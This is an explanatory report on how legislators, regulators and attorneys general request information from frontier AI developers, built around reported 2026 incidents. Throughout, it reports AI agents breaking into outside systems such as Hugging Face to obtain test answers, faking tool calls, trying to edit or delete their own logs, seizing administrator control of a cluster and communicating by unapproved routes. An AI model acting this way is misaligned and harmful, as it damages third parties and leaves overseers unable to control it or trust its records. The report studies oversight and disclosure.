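# Government requests for information from frontier AI developers: who may ask and what they can obtain

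## The officials, the information and the ways of asking

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each statute sets its own threshold for which companies count, usually based on the computing power used in training or on revenue. Government officials use letters, agreements, reporting duties and legal orders to try to learn what these companies know about their systems. A developer may decline a voluntary request, such as a senator's letter or an invitation to brief a committee, but it cannot lawfully ignore compulsory process, which is a legal demand that a court or a penalty can enforce.

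People have long worried that officials know too little about what goes on inside these companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that regulators who do not understand the technology and the firms behind it will regulate the wrong things, and observed that what insight existed into either came mostly from non-governmental bodies. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the paper, so the case for giving governments more information came from within the industry as well as from its critics. In the summer of 2026, officials in several governments had a concrete reason to want that information.

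### The July 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out long series of actions on their own. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know whose model was responsible.

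OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, as did METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations it had asked to review the event. According to MeriTalk's summary of that review, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July.

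How OpenAI discovered the activity remained in dispute. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered it internally, but gave no date. Fifteen state attorneys general, in a letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026), asserted that OpenAI worked out its own role only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. OpenAI has dated alerts and internal messages that would probably settle the question.

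Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after reading OpenAI's announcement and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three by then, and neither had noticed anything. Without this review, it is hard to see how any official would have known to ask about the incidents.

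### What a developer holds that a government does not

The information falls into six kinds, which differ in how much they prove and in how risky they are to hand over.

Documents and policies, including safety policies, testing procedures, emails and minutes, are the most familiar kind of information officials request. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office (2026), 29 members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI which internal protocols governed the reporting of incidents to its leadership, law enforcement and governments. A policy shows only what staff were supposed to do, so the members also asked whether OpenAI had followed those protocols.

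Test results are the scores and findings from trials of a model. They mean little unless the reader knows the conditions of the trial, because a developer may test a model with fewer safeguards than the public version has. The House members therefore asked which tools and credentials OpenAI had given the models in the incident, and whether those models had the same safety training as its public ones.

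Incident records and logs give an official more direct evidence of what happened. Logs are the recorded actions, messages and reasoning text of an AI system during a run. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from one intrusion and used a language model to read them. An office with lawyers and no engineers would learn little from such a file. It would also have to check the file's accuracy, because MeriTalk reports that METR and Redwood found agents had faked tool calls (an agent's instructions to other programs) in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though on a small scale. A victim may also hold part of the record, as Hugging Face did, which gives officials a second place to ask.

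The number of incidents is harder to get from anyone but the developer. In a later civil suit, California alleged that OpenAI had admitted to investigators more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing and had made 27 of them public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. This is a plaintiff's claim, but it suggests how many incidents a developer might not make public.

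Some important information is never written down, so officials have to get it from staff, whether through informal briefings, written answers or testimony under oath. In *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's office ordered OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Investigators can use such names to find people worth questioning, but disclosing them could also expose employees who spoke up in confidence.

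Officials who can query or test a model can check a developer's claims directly. They might enter prompts and collect the replies, or run long trials with the safeguards off. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review with METR that would include all the transcripts and "sampling access to the relevant models". Such access depends on the model still being available. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted its unreleased model after the Hugging Face incident and restricted researchers' access to it, so an outside tester would need OpenAI to restore it.

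The last kind of information is the weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model itself. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's supervision and can try to strip out its safeguards. Copies also spread, and Anderljung and colleagues give an example from 2023, when Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers on application and users posted them on several websites within a week. The published letters and the Alabama subpoena do not ask for weights by name. Alabama's demand for "all materials" relating to the unreleased model might cover them if read very literally, though nothing suggests that the state wants them.

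### Who asks

Individual legislators need the least permission to request information but have the least power to obtain it. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI on his own authority and asked, among other things, whether the company had restricted what METR and Redwood could see (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). A letter from a committee chair carries more weight because congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are formal orders to produce documents or give testimony. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee, normally cannot issue one alone. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September. He also began with a letter.

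Federal agencies and state attorneys general request information to enforce particular laws, and those laws shape what they ask. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, so its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic covered marketing materials and privacy policies as well as security incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that Alabama's subpoena rests on a single state statute about deceptive trade practices. California's Office of Emergency Services has a narrower role, receiving incident reports that state law requires developers to send.

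The European Commission has regulatory authority across the European Union's member states. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines.

Testing institutes want to try the models themselves. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test frontier models with the developers' consent. They have staff who can interpret log files, but no power to demand them from developers.

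### From a letter to an inspection

These officials have a ladder of instruments, and each step up changes what happens when a developer declines.

The weakest requests are letters and invitations to briefings, which a developer can decline without legal consequence. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about the hacking ability of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP records more public pressure as the consequence. A legislator can also write again, as Representative Casar did on 2 September. In that second letter, which his office published, he called OpenAI's reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs. A request to preserve evidence has a little more force. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep eleven classes of material and warned that failing to do so could bring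 court sanctions if they later sued.

An agreement sets terms for continuing access, typically so that an institute can test models. A developer can refuse to sign or, unless the terms provide otherwise, stop cooperating later, in which case the institute has no obvious remedy. The Commission was in a similar position before August. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reported in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if it needed it, once its enforcement powers began.

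The next method is a standing reporting duty, which legally requires developers to send specified information to an official without waiting for a request. A developer that fails to report breaks the law and faces whatever penalty the legislature set. But officials receive only the categories of information listed in the law, and they may never learn that a report is missing, especially when the victims of an incident have not noticed the incident themselves.

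A subpoena lets an official choose the questions. US agencies often use a similar tool, the civil investigative demand (CID), to obtain documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit. The FTC can also issue a section 6(b) order, which requires a company to file a special report. The agency can use these orders for a study without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Developers can resist by bargaining over scope, objecting in court, or claiming a privilege such as the one that protects legal advice. Alabama's instructions require OpenAI to list each document it withholds as privileged, with the author, the recipients and the reason. If a company refuses to comply, the agency or attorney general generally has to ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the court risks punishment for contempt. Congress can also vote to hold a witness in contempt.

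The Commission has a more direct route, since it can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lawyer named Righini told CNBC, in remarks that Webull carried, that a provider can be fined for withholding what the Commission asked for, misleading it or denying its evaluators access to a model, even if the model is safe.

Inspection, at the top of the scale, lets officials look for themselves instead of waiting for the company to send something. Anderljung and colleagues listed site investigations and compulsory audits among the powers that a regulator of frontier AI may need. The EU now has a form of inspection in its power to evaluate models. The Commission also reserves the right to interview staff during investigations, according to Fortune (2026). A developer that blocks an evaluation can be fined for that alone.

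Voluntary testing can produce better information than a legal demand. Testing with consent, UK AISI found first-hand that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. The House members cited this finding in their letter to OpenAI. A subpoena for documents might have produced a description of such behaviour, but only if someone at the company had already found it.

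### Who asked after the incidents

The first requests came within two weeks of OpenAI's acknowledgement. The chairman and ranking member of the House cybersecurity subcommittee jointly asked for a briefing in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). On the same day, Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already talking to both companies. Rozen's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) covered the House members' letter to OpenAI and a separate one to Anthropic.

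Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients of the Commission's requests. The Commission did not name them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), so it is unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. The date of Hawley's letter comes from Deccan Chronicle, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* confirms the California subpoena. PYMNTS dates the FTC's demands to 14 October but the first press report of them to 9 October, so at least one date must be wrong. The table omits a 42-state subpoena to OpenAI, which came before the July incidents. Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, dates it to 12 June.

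| Date (2026) | Who asked | Whom | Instrument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Chairman and ranking member, House cybersecurity subcommittee | OpenAI | Joint letter requesting a briefing | House Homeland Security Committee Democrats |
| 31 July (reported) | European Commission | OpenAI, Anthropic | Talks, before its enforcement powers began | Foo |
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | OpenAI | Letter asking it to preserve evidence | Iowa Attorney General's office |
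| 10 August | 29 House members | OpenAI | Letter, answers due 24 August | Representative Casar's office |
| 10 August | 22 House members | Anthropic | Letter | Rozen |
| 20 August | Alabama attorney general | OpenAI | Subpoena, answer due 14 September | The Next Web |
| 26 August (reported) | European Commission | More than 30 AI companies, not named | Information requests under the EU AI Act | Borak |
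| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal | OpenAI | Letter, answers due 24 September | Senator Blumenthal's office |
| 9 September | Senator Hawley, subcommittee chair | OpenAI | Letter opening an investigation, answers and documents due 1 October | Axios |
| Autumn | California attorney general | OpenAI | Subpoena | CBS News |
| 14 October (date uncertain) | Federal Trade Commission | OpenAI, Anthropic | Civil investigative demands | PYMNTS |

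## Deciding what to ask for

A good request makes clear what the developer has to produce, so that the official can check whether it has done so. Many of the requests in the summer of 2026 were lists of questions, which a company can answer truthfully while leaving out what the official most wanted to know. Whoever drafts a request has to decide whether to ask for an account or the records behind it, how many incidents and how much material to cover, how long the duty to answer lasts, and where officials will read the material.

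### An account or the records behind it

An account is the company's own description of what happened. An office without engineers can use it, and investigators can learn from it which records exist. In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, eleven days before the start of the activity that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. On-call staff traced the alert to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. An official who has read this can ask for the alert, the staff's messages and the name of whoever decided whether to stop the run.

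A company's account of an incident mixes what the logs contain with the company's interpretation of them. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). It relied on the models' written reasoning, which treated the real internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on that reasoning. It had re-run the models from points within the original transcripts. An internal research model, which had stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, carried on in most of the re-runs. The original transcripts had not changed, but an office that held only the July account could not have tested it.

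House members recognised this weakness in their letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), which asked whether the company had checked the models' stated beliefs by any method other than reading transcripts. But question 9 let Anthropic either provide the reasoning text or "characterize in detail" what it showed, and most companies would choose to describe the text rather than provide it.

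Logs can be too long for reviewers to read in full, and they can be incomplete. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the METR and Redwood reviewers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time. Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action. It is usually best to ask for both the logs and an account that cites a log entry for every factual claim, so that a small office can check the claims that matter most.

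### One incident or every incident

A request about one incident can require detailed technical information. According to The Decoder, METR's list of what an inquiry should establish includes which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Someone also has to decide where the incident begins and ends. OpenAI set the reviewers' window at 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been leaving each other messages in Artifactory, its internal store of software packages, since May, and that agents gained administrator control of one of its computing clusters on 19 July. The window therefore missed both the origins of the behaviour and its most serious consequence inside OpenAI.

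A count of all incidents shows whether a well-known incident was isolated, but the number depends on how thoroughly the company searched. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". The count may therefore leave out milder cases. The number also depends on whether the company counts incidents or runs, because the four incidents involved seven runs, four of them against the same company. An official who asks for a count should also ask what the company searched, how it searched and what it decided was too minor to include.

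### A sample or everything

Random samples often miss rare events. Anthropic's first review found six relevant runs among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six, and an official would have needed to sample about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance.

Samples are much better for checking whether a set of records is complete. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

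They could reach that figure only because OpenAI had widened the dataset. It had first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by searching for the message board's location. Outsiders can check a simple search rule like this much more easily than a company's judgement of what is relevant.

Asking for everything avoids the selection problem, but no government office will read 481 million transcripts, and such a large demand gives the company a good argument that the burden is unreasonable. A workable compromise is to request every record of each confirmed incident and a random sample of what the company dismissed.

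### One answer or a continuing duty

A government can tailor a one-off request to a particular event, but the answer goes out of date. Anthropic's July total was wrong within weeks. At a minimum, the request should require the company to correct its answer if it learns more.

A continuing duty to report works better for information that changes, such as which models a company uses and how it monitors them. That duty needs a standard list of what to report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early one. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, including current training runs. Reports on risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that filed reports themselves. The reports would cover near misses as well as actual harm. The paper also warned that a duty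 to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less rigorously, and suggested shielding companies from liability arising from their reports. An attorney general who hopes to use the reports in a lawsuit may object to that protection.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) focuses on the models that developers use for their own work. It defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. It sorts disclosures about these models into four categories.

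| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models, benchmark scores, share of computing used by internal models | Outsiders can follow the pace of progress and spot sudden jumps | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up; repeated testing is a burden |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human steering, share of changes to the training process that experts review | Outsiders can estimate how much harm an internal accident could do | Exposes proprietary methods; high autonomy may attract criticism |
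| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls, attempts to defeat them, results of misalignment tests | Gives evidence that safeguards work; experts can find weak points | Helps attackers evade safeguards; poor results damage the company's reputation |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, how staff report incidents, planned responses to worrying behaviour | Outsiders can judge internal risk management | May discourage self-scrutiny; companies may point to weaker rivals as an excuse |

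Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the details in confidence. They would require a report after any significant change in internal use, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. The 90-day deadline is easier to enforce, because the other trigger depends on the developer noticing and admitting a significant change.

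They would start with four disclosures: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a number. A company could answer the others with a few vague paragraphs, so a regulator adopting the list would need to make those three requests more specific.

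Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports but believe developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since a false report is discovered only if contrary evidence emerges, and victims may notice nothing, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

### A copy or a visit

An office with its own copy can reread the material, analyze it with its own tools and use it in court, but must also protect it. Kolt and colleagues said that government recipients need strong information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. An office without strong information security should hesitate to take the OpenAI logs, because they show agents sharing stolen credentials and attack methods.

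Reviewers who visit the developer can examine material without it having to be moved. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and raised tenfold the limit on how fast they could process text. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their published report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty pieces of raw reasoning. They admitted that some drafting decisions were influenced by the fear of discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing invitations.

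Anthropic has since agreed on broader terms with METR. METR's review is due to last eight weeks, with a possible extension, and covers transcripts from outside the incident period. Anthropic employees may share confidential information. Officials planning a visit should settle the same points in writing beforehand, along with who may run searches and who decides on redactions.

### Question 10, rewritten

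In question 10 of their letter, the House members asked Anthropic how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its "authorized container". They also asked whether each case arose in training, evaluation or internal use, and how many Anthropic had disclosed. This was worth asking because outsiders cannot see most such events. As a legal demand, though, the wording would give a company a lot of discretion in how to answer.

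| Words in the question | How a developer could read them narrowly |
|---|---|
| "internally deployed model" | Only models that staff use for work, leaving out models under test |
| "authorized container" | Only the software enclosure, leaving out a test network that a contractor left open to the internet |
| "accessing", "obtaining", "evading", "modifying" | A complete list of successful acts, leaving out failed attempts |
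| "how many times" | Only cases the company has already found, with several runs counted as one |
| "In the past year" | The previous calendar year |
| "disclosed to any government body", a third party or the public | One combined total, which hides whether the victims were among those told |

The first reading would weaken the request most, because all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations. Even Charnock and colleagues' definition does not clearly cover a model that is itself being tested. In the parallel letter to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the members asked slightly more broadly about any "model or agent" that left its "authorized boundary". OpenAI could still argue that the question did not cover the May message board, since agents built it inside a tool they were allowed to use, with credentials OpenAI had given them.

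An office with compulsory powers could instead demand the following. (Custodians are the people or teams who hold the records.)

1. Definitions. "Model" means any version of an AI model, released or not, and any agent running on it. "Run" means any session of training, testing or internal work by the company or its contractors. "Boundary" means the systems, accounts, credentials and permissions that the company intended the model to use, as shown by its prompts, settings and test plans. If these conflict, the most restrictive applies. "Event" means any act or attempt by a model to cross the boundary, use credentials for an unapproved purpose, evade or alter monitoring or logs, change its own permissions, or communicate with another run by an unapproved route.
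2. Period. Cover 10 August 2025 to 9 August 2026. Correct the answer within 14 days of discovering any further event from that period.
3. Custodians. Search the records of the training, evaluation, security and internal-tools teams, and any contractor records the company has a right to obtain. Name any custodian whose records the company did not search.
4. Format. State the number of events and the number of runs. Treat runs that attacked the same target or worked together as one event. Provide a spreadsheet with one row per event, giving the run identifiers, model version, setting, systems affected, date of discovery, and separate dates of disclosure to each agency, each affected party and the public. Attach the original logs in machine-readable form, with the time of each action, and list any gaps.
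5. Sampling rule. State how many runs took place, how many the company searched and by what method. Produce the logs of every event, of 500 runs that the search flagged but reviewers dismissed, and of 500 that it did not flag. The requesting office will choose both samples at random from a full list of run identifiers.
6. Certification. A named senior officer must certify, after reasonable inquiry, that the answer is complete and accurate, or state what is missing and why.

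The figures of 14 days and 500 runs are judgement calls. If none of the 500 unflagged runs contained an event, the office could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.6%. In a pool as large as the one Anthropic scanned, that could still leave nearly three million runs containing an event. The sample would expose a careless search but would not rule out rare events. The office could also ask the company to test its search on known incidents. Anthropic's wider scan found all four of its incidents again, though the company knew about them when it ran the scan.

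The members also asked which internal systems a compromised model could use to influence the training or testing of its successors. The rewritten demand leaves this out because the answer would reveal the company's weak points. Officials would do better to examine this information on the developer's premises.

### Preservation requests

An official should first send a preservation request, which asks a company to keep specified material and suspend routine deletion while the government decides what to demand. The request can go out within a day because officials don't need to settle their final questions before sending it.

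A request to preserve logs should come early because the normal response to a break-in can destroy evidence. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory system offline and preserved its storage. After further alerts on 19 July, it wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and started rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. These were sensible ways to remove an intruder, but an investigator would want to know whether OpenAI had copied every disk first. The fifteen attorneys general sent their preservation letter on 3 August, about two weeks later. The House members did not ask either company to preserve anything.

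The agents also put the record at risk. Wijk and colleagues found that many had looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts. Agents had administrator access to the cluster running Artifactory by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. The reviewers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy but could not rule it out.

A useful request specifies the logs and their timestamps, prompts, scoring code, security alerts, staff messages, disk copies and the exact model versions involved. Officials should also ask how long the company normally keeps each kind of record. Anthropic has said that it "generally" stores transcripts of benchmark tests, so it is unclear which ones it does not keep. Officials should also send requests to contractors and victims, who may hold records that the developer lacks. Asking for a digital fingerprint of each file lets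 officials check later that nobody has changed it.

A preservation letter may not be binding on its own, but a company that destroys evidence after receiving one will find it harder to tell a US court that it had not expected a lawsuit. Preservation can conflict with the wish to put a dangerous model out of reach. After locking away its research model, OpenAI began changing the encryption keys, so a preservation request should cover the keys as well as the model.

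## Letters from legislators who cannot compel an answer

Any member of Congress can write to a company, publish the letter and set a deadline, but cannot enforce the deadline alone. In the summer of 2026, most of the legislators asking about the AI incidents were Democrats, then the minority in both chambers. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* pointed out that minority members could not convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena.

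### What a member can do alone

A letter has more force once the member publishes it, because journalists can then compare the questions with the reply. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released his letters to OpenAI and Anthropic on 10 August, the day he sent them. On 2 September his office published *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), a press release that linked to both companies' replies and criticised them.

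Members can also invite a company to brief them privately. Its staff may speak more freely about a security flaw when nobody will publish their words, and they can discuss classified material with people cleared to hear it. But outsiders cannot check what the company said.

A member who wants sworn testimony has to persuade someone with more power. On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings where the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. A spokesman for Johnson had not responded to requests for comment when MeriTalk published *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. In mid-September, ten House members from both parties asked House leaders to take up AI safety legislation, writing that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern".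 According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, the House was about to leave a day early for a recess lasting through the midterm elections.

### Why companies answer anyway

Companies seldom explain why they answer optional letters, but reputation is probably one reason. Journalists can easily write about an unanswered letter, and a reply gives the company some influence over the coverage. The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems* took its headline from OpenAI's reply to Casar, although The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already described the shutdown work in its own public report.

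A reply might also affect future laws. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill then pending in the House, would let US officials order companies to shut down dangerous models. A company building its own shutdown system can argue that it needs less supervision. It is unclear whether OpenAI had the bill in mind.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will control subpoenas from January 2027, so a company that ignored a minority member in August may face the same person as a committee chair. The National Law Review has advised companies to compile an inventory of their AI incidents and prepare executives to testify.

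All these motives favour sending a reply. They do much less to encourage a company to disclose something damaging that nobody outside knows about.

### The August letters and the replies

Casar and Representative Doris Matsui of California led the signatories of both letters. Casar's office published both sets of numbered questions, 23 for OpenAI and 17 for Anthropic (Greg Casar's office, 2026), many of them in several parts. The members also asked both companies to release their logs publicly. The answers and logs were due on 24 August.

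Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI on 31 August, according to the follow-up letters Casar sent on 2 September. The Next Web mistakenly gave that date for OpenAI's reply.

The table matches the questions with the replies as Casar described them in his letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, supplemented by press reports. "Incomplete" means that Casar, a critic, said the company had not fully answered. He presented his lists as examples, so the companies may have left other questions unanswered.

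| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | None released | None released |
| Timeline and data taken | Q1: published reports cover much of the timeline; nothing on what became of the stolen credentials and data | Q1: gave some dates |
| Number of times models reached the internet without permission | Q4: a footnote mentioned earlier activity in May and June, with no count | Not asked |
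| Earlier warnings | Q6: no mention of warnings from two employees | Q4: incomplete |
| Preventing a recurrence | Q7: described new safeguards; silent on a guarantee and on self-improving AI | Q7: silent on a guarantee and on self-improving AI |
| Monitoring | Q8: nothing on reports of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | Q8: no specific complaint |
| Risk level under the company's safety framework | Q11: no answer | Not asked |
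| Task prompts, scoring and reasoning text | Q12: published reports describe the prompt and scoring without releasing them | Q9: incomplete |
| Number of times models exceeded their limits, and whom the company told | Q13: no answer | Q10: no answer |
| Whether the company has found every incident | Q18: no answer | Q13: incomplete |
| Reporting rules and contact with governments | Q21: named no agency | Q14: incomplete |
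| Attempts to obtain money | Not asked | Q15: incomplete |
| Evidence for what the models believed | Not asked | Q16: described experiments, with little on their results |
| What the company still does not know | Q23: no specific complaint | Q17: incomplete |
| Remaining questions | Q2, 3, 5, 9, 10, 14–17, 19, 20 and 22: no specific complaint | Q2, 3, 5, 6, 11 and 12: no specific complaint |

By this count, members found fault with ten of OpenAI's 23 answers and nine of Anthropic's 17.

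OpenAI largely referred the members to existing material: a talk at the Black Hat security conference, its own blog post, the METR and Redwood review, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. This was reasonable for questions about how the intrusion happened, since those reports contained more detail than a letter could. But they covered one incident, so OpenAI could not use them to answer questions about how often such incidents happened. Casar wrote that the reply revealed significant security errors. The reply also described new safeguards, including closer monitoring of the tools agents use and tighter limits on internet access during safety tests.

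Anthropic seems to have given more of an account of its own. It said its transcript review began on 23 July. It described how its Mythos 5 model had recognised that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, and had then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. On question 16, about testing the models' stated beliefs, it said it had run follow-up experiments, but it published findings from its re-runs only later.

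Some of Casar's criticism concerned information he had not requested. He faulted Anthropic for not saying what period and types of test its 141,006 runs covered, though the August letter had not asked for this. He also wrote that question 4 had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the contractor running the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. The question had asked whether anyone had warned Anthropic that it was at risk of such an incident. A company could truthfully say that nobody had warned it even if an engineer had seen strange network traffic.

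The request for logs had a different weakness. The members wanted the companies to publish them, and OpenAI could reasonably refuse because its logs contained stolen credentials and attack methods. The members did not offer in either August letter to have staff read the logs in confidence, which would have been harder to refuse. Casar later complained, correctly, that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release", but the members had not asked for even that much access for themselves.

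### What the reply left out

Question 6 asked OpenAI whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. Casar and 19 other House Democrats returned to the subject in a letter on 29 October (covered in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Citing The New York Times, they wrote that, months before the breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned any of this.

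The members learned of the warnings from a newspaper. When a legislator cannot demand documents, employees and journalists are the main check on whether a company's answer was complete.

The October letter was largely about that check. OpenAI had fired three safety researchers after finding that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt, one of the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they never gave its confidential information to outsiders. The members asked what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They wanted answers to their 11 sets of questions by 13 November.

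### The legal risk of a false answer

A company may decline to answer a legislator, but lying to one can be a crime. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government, even when not under oath, faces up to five years in prison in most cases. In 2018 Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to making false statements in a letter to two congressional intelligence committees.

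Section 1001 applies more narrowly to Congress, however. Apart from administrative matters and documents that must be submitted by law, it covers only investigations or reviews carried out under the authority of a committee, subcommittee or other congressional body. Casar and his colleagues wrote as individual members and did not invoke a committee's authority, so the section probably did not cover the replies. It would be more likely to cover a false statement in a briefing requested by a subcommittee chair, but prosecutors would still have to show that the subcommittee was conducting an investigation or review.

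Other laws may apply to a false reply, no matter who asked the question. A reply that misled investors could be securities fraud, a serious concern for OpenAI, which had filed for a stock market listing in June. If it misled customers, the FTC or a state attorney general might treat it as a deceptive business practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. However, the Act excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and it defines catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A false date in the Hugging Face timeline might therefore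 fall outside the Act.

Legislators cannot use these laws to punish the company directly; a prosecutor, regulator or investor would have to act. But by posting the replies online, Casar made it easier for an attorney general to compare them with internal documents obtained by subpoena. The National Law Review has advised companies to make sure their public statements about safety match their internal records.

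Leaving something out is much safer for a company than saying something false. In 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out the concealment convictions of David Safavian, a former government official, rejecting the prosecutors' argument that someone who chooses to answer officials' questions must disclose every relevant fact. If a company has no legal duty to disclose, leaving one question unanswered in a voluntary letter is unlikely to be criminal concealment. A partial answer can still be illegal if what it leaves out makes the rest misleading, particularly under securities and consumer law.

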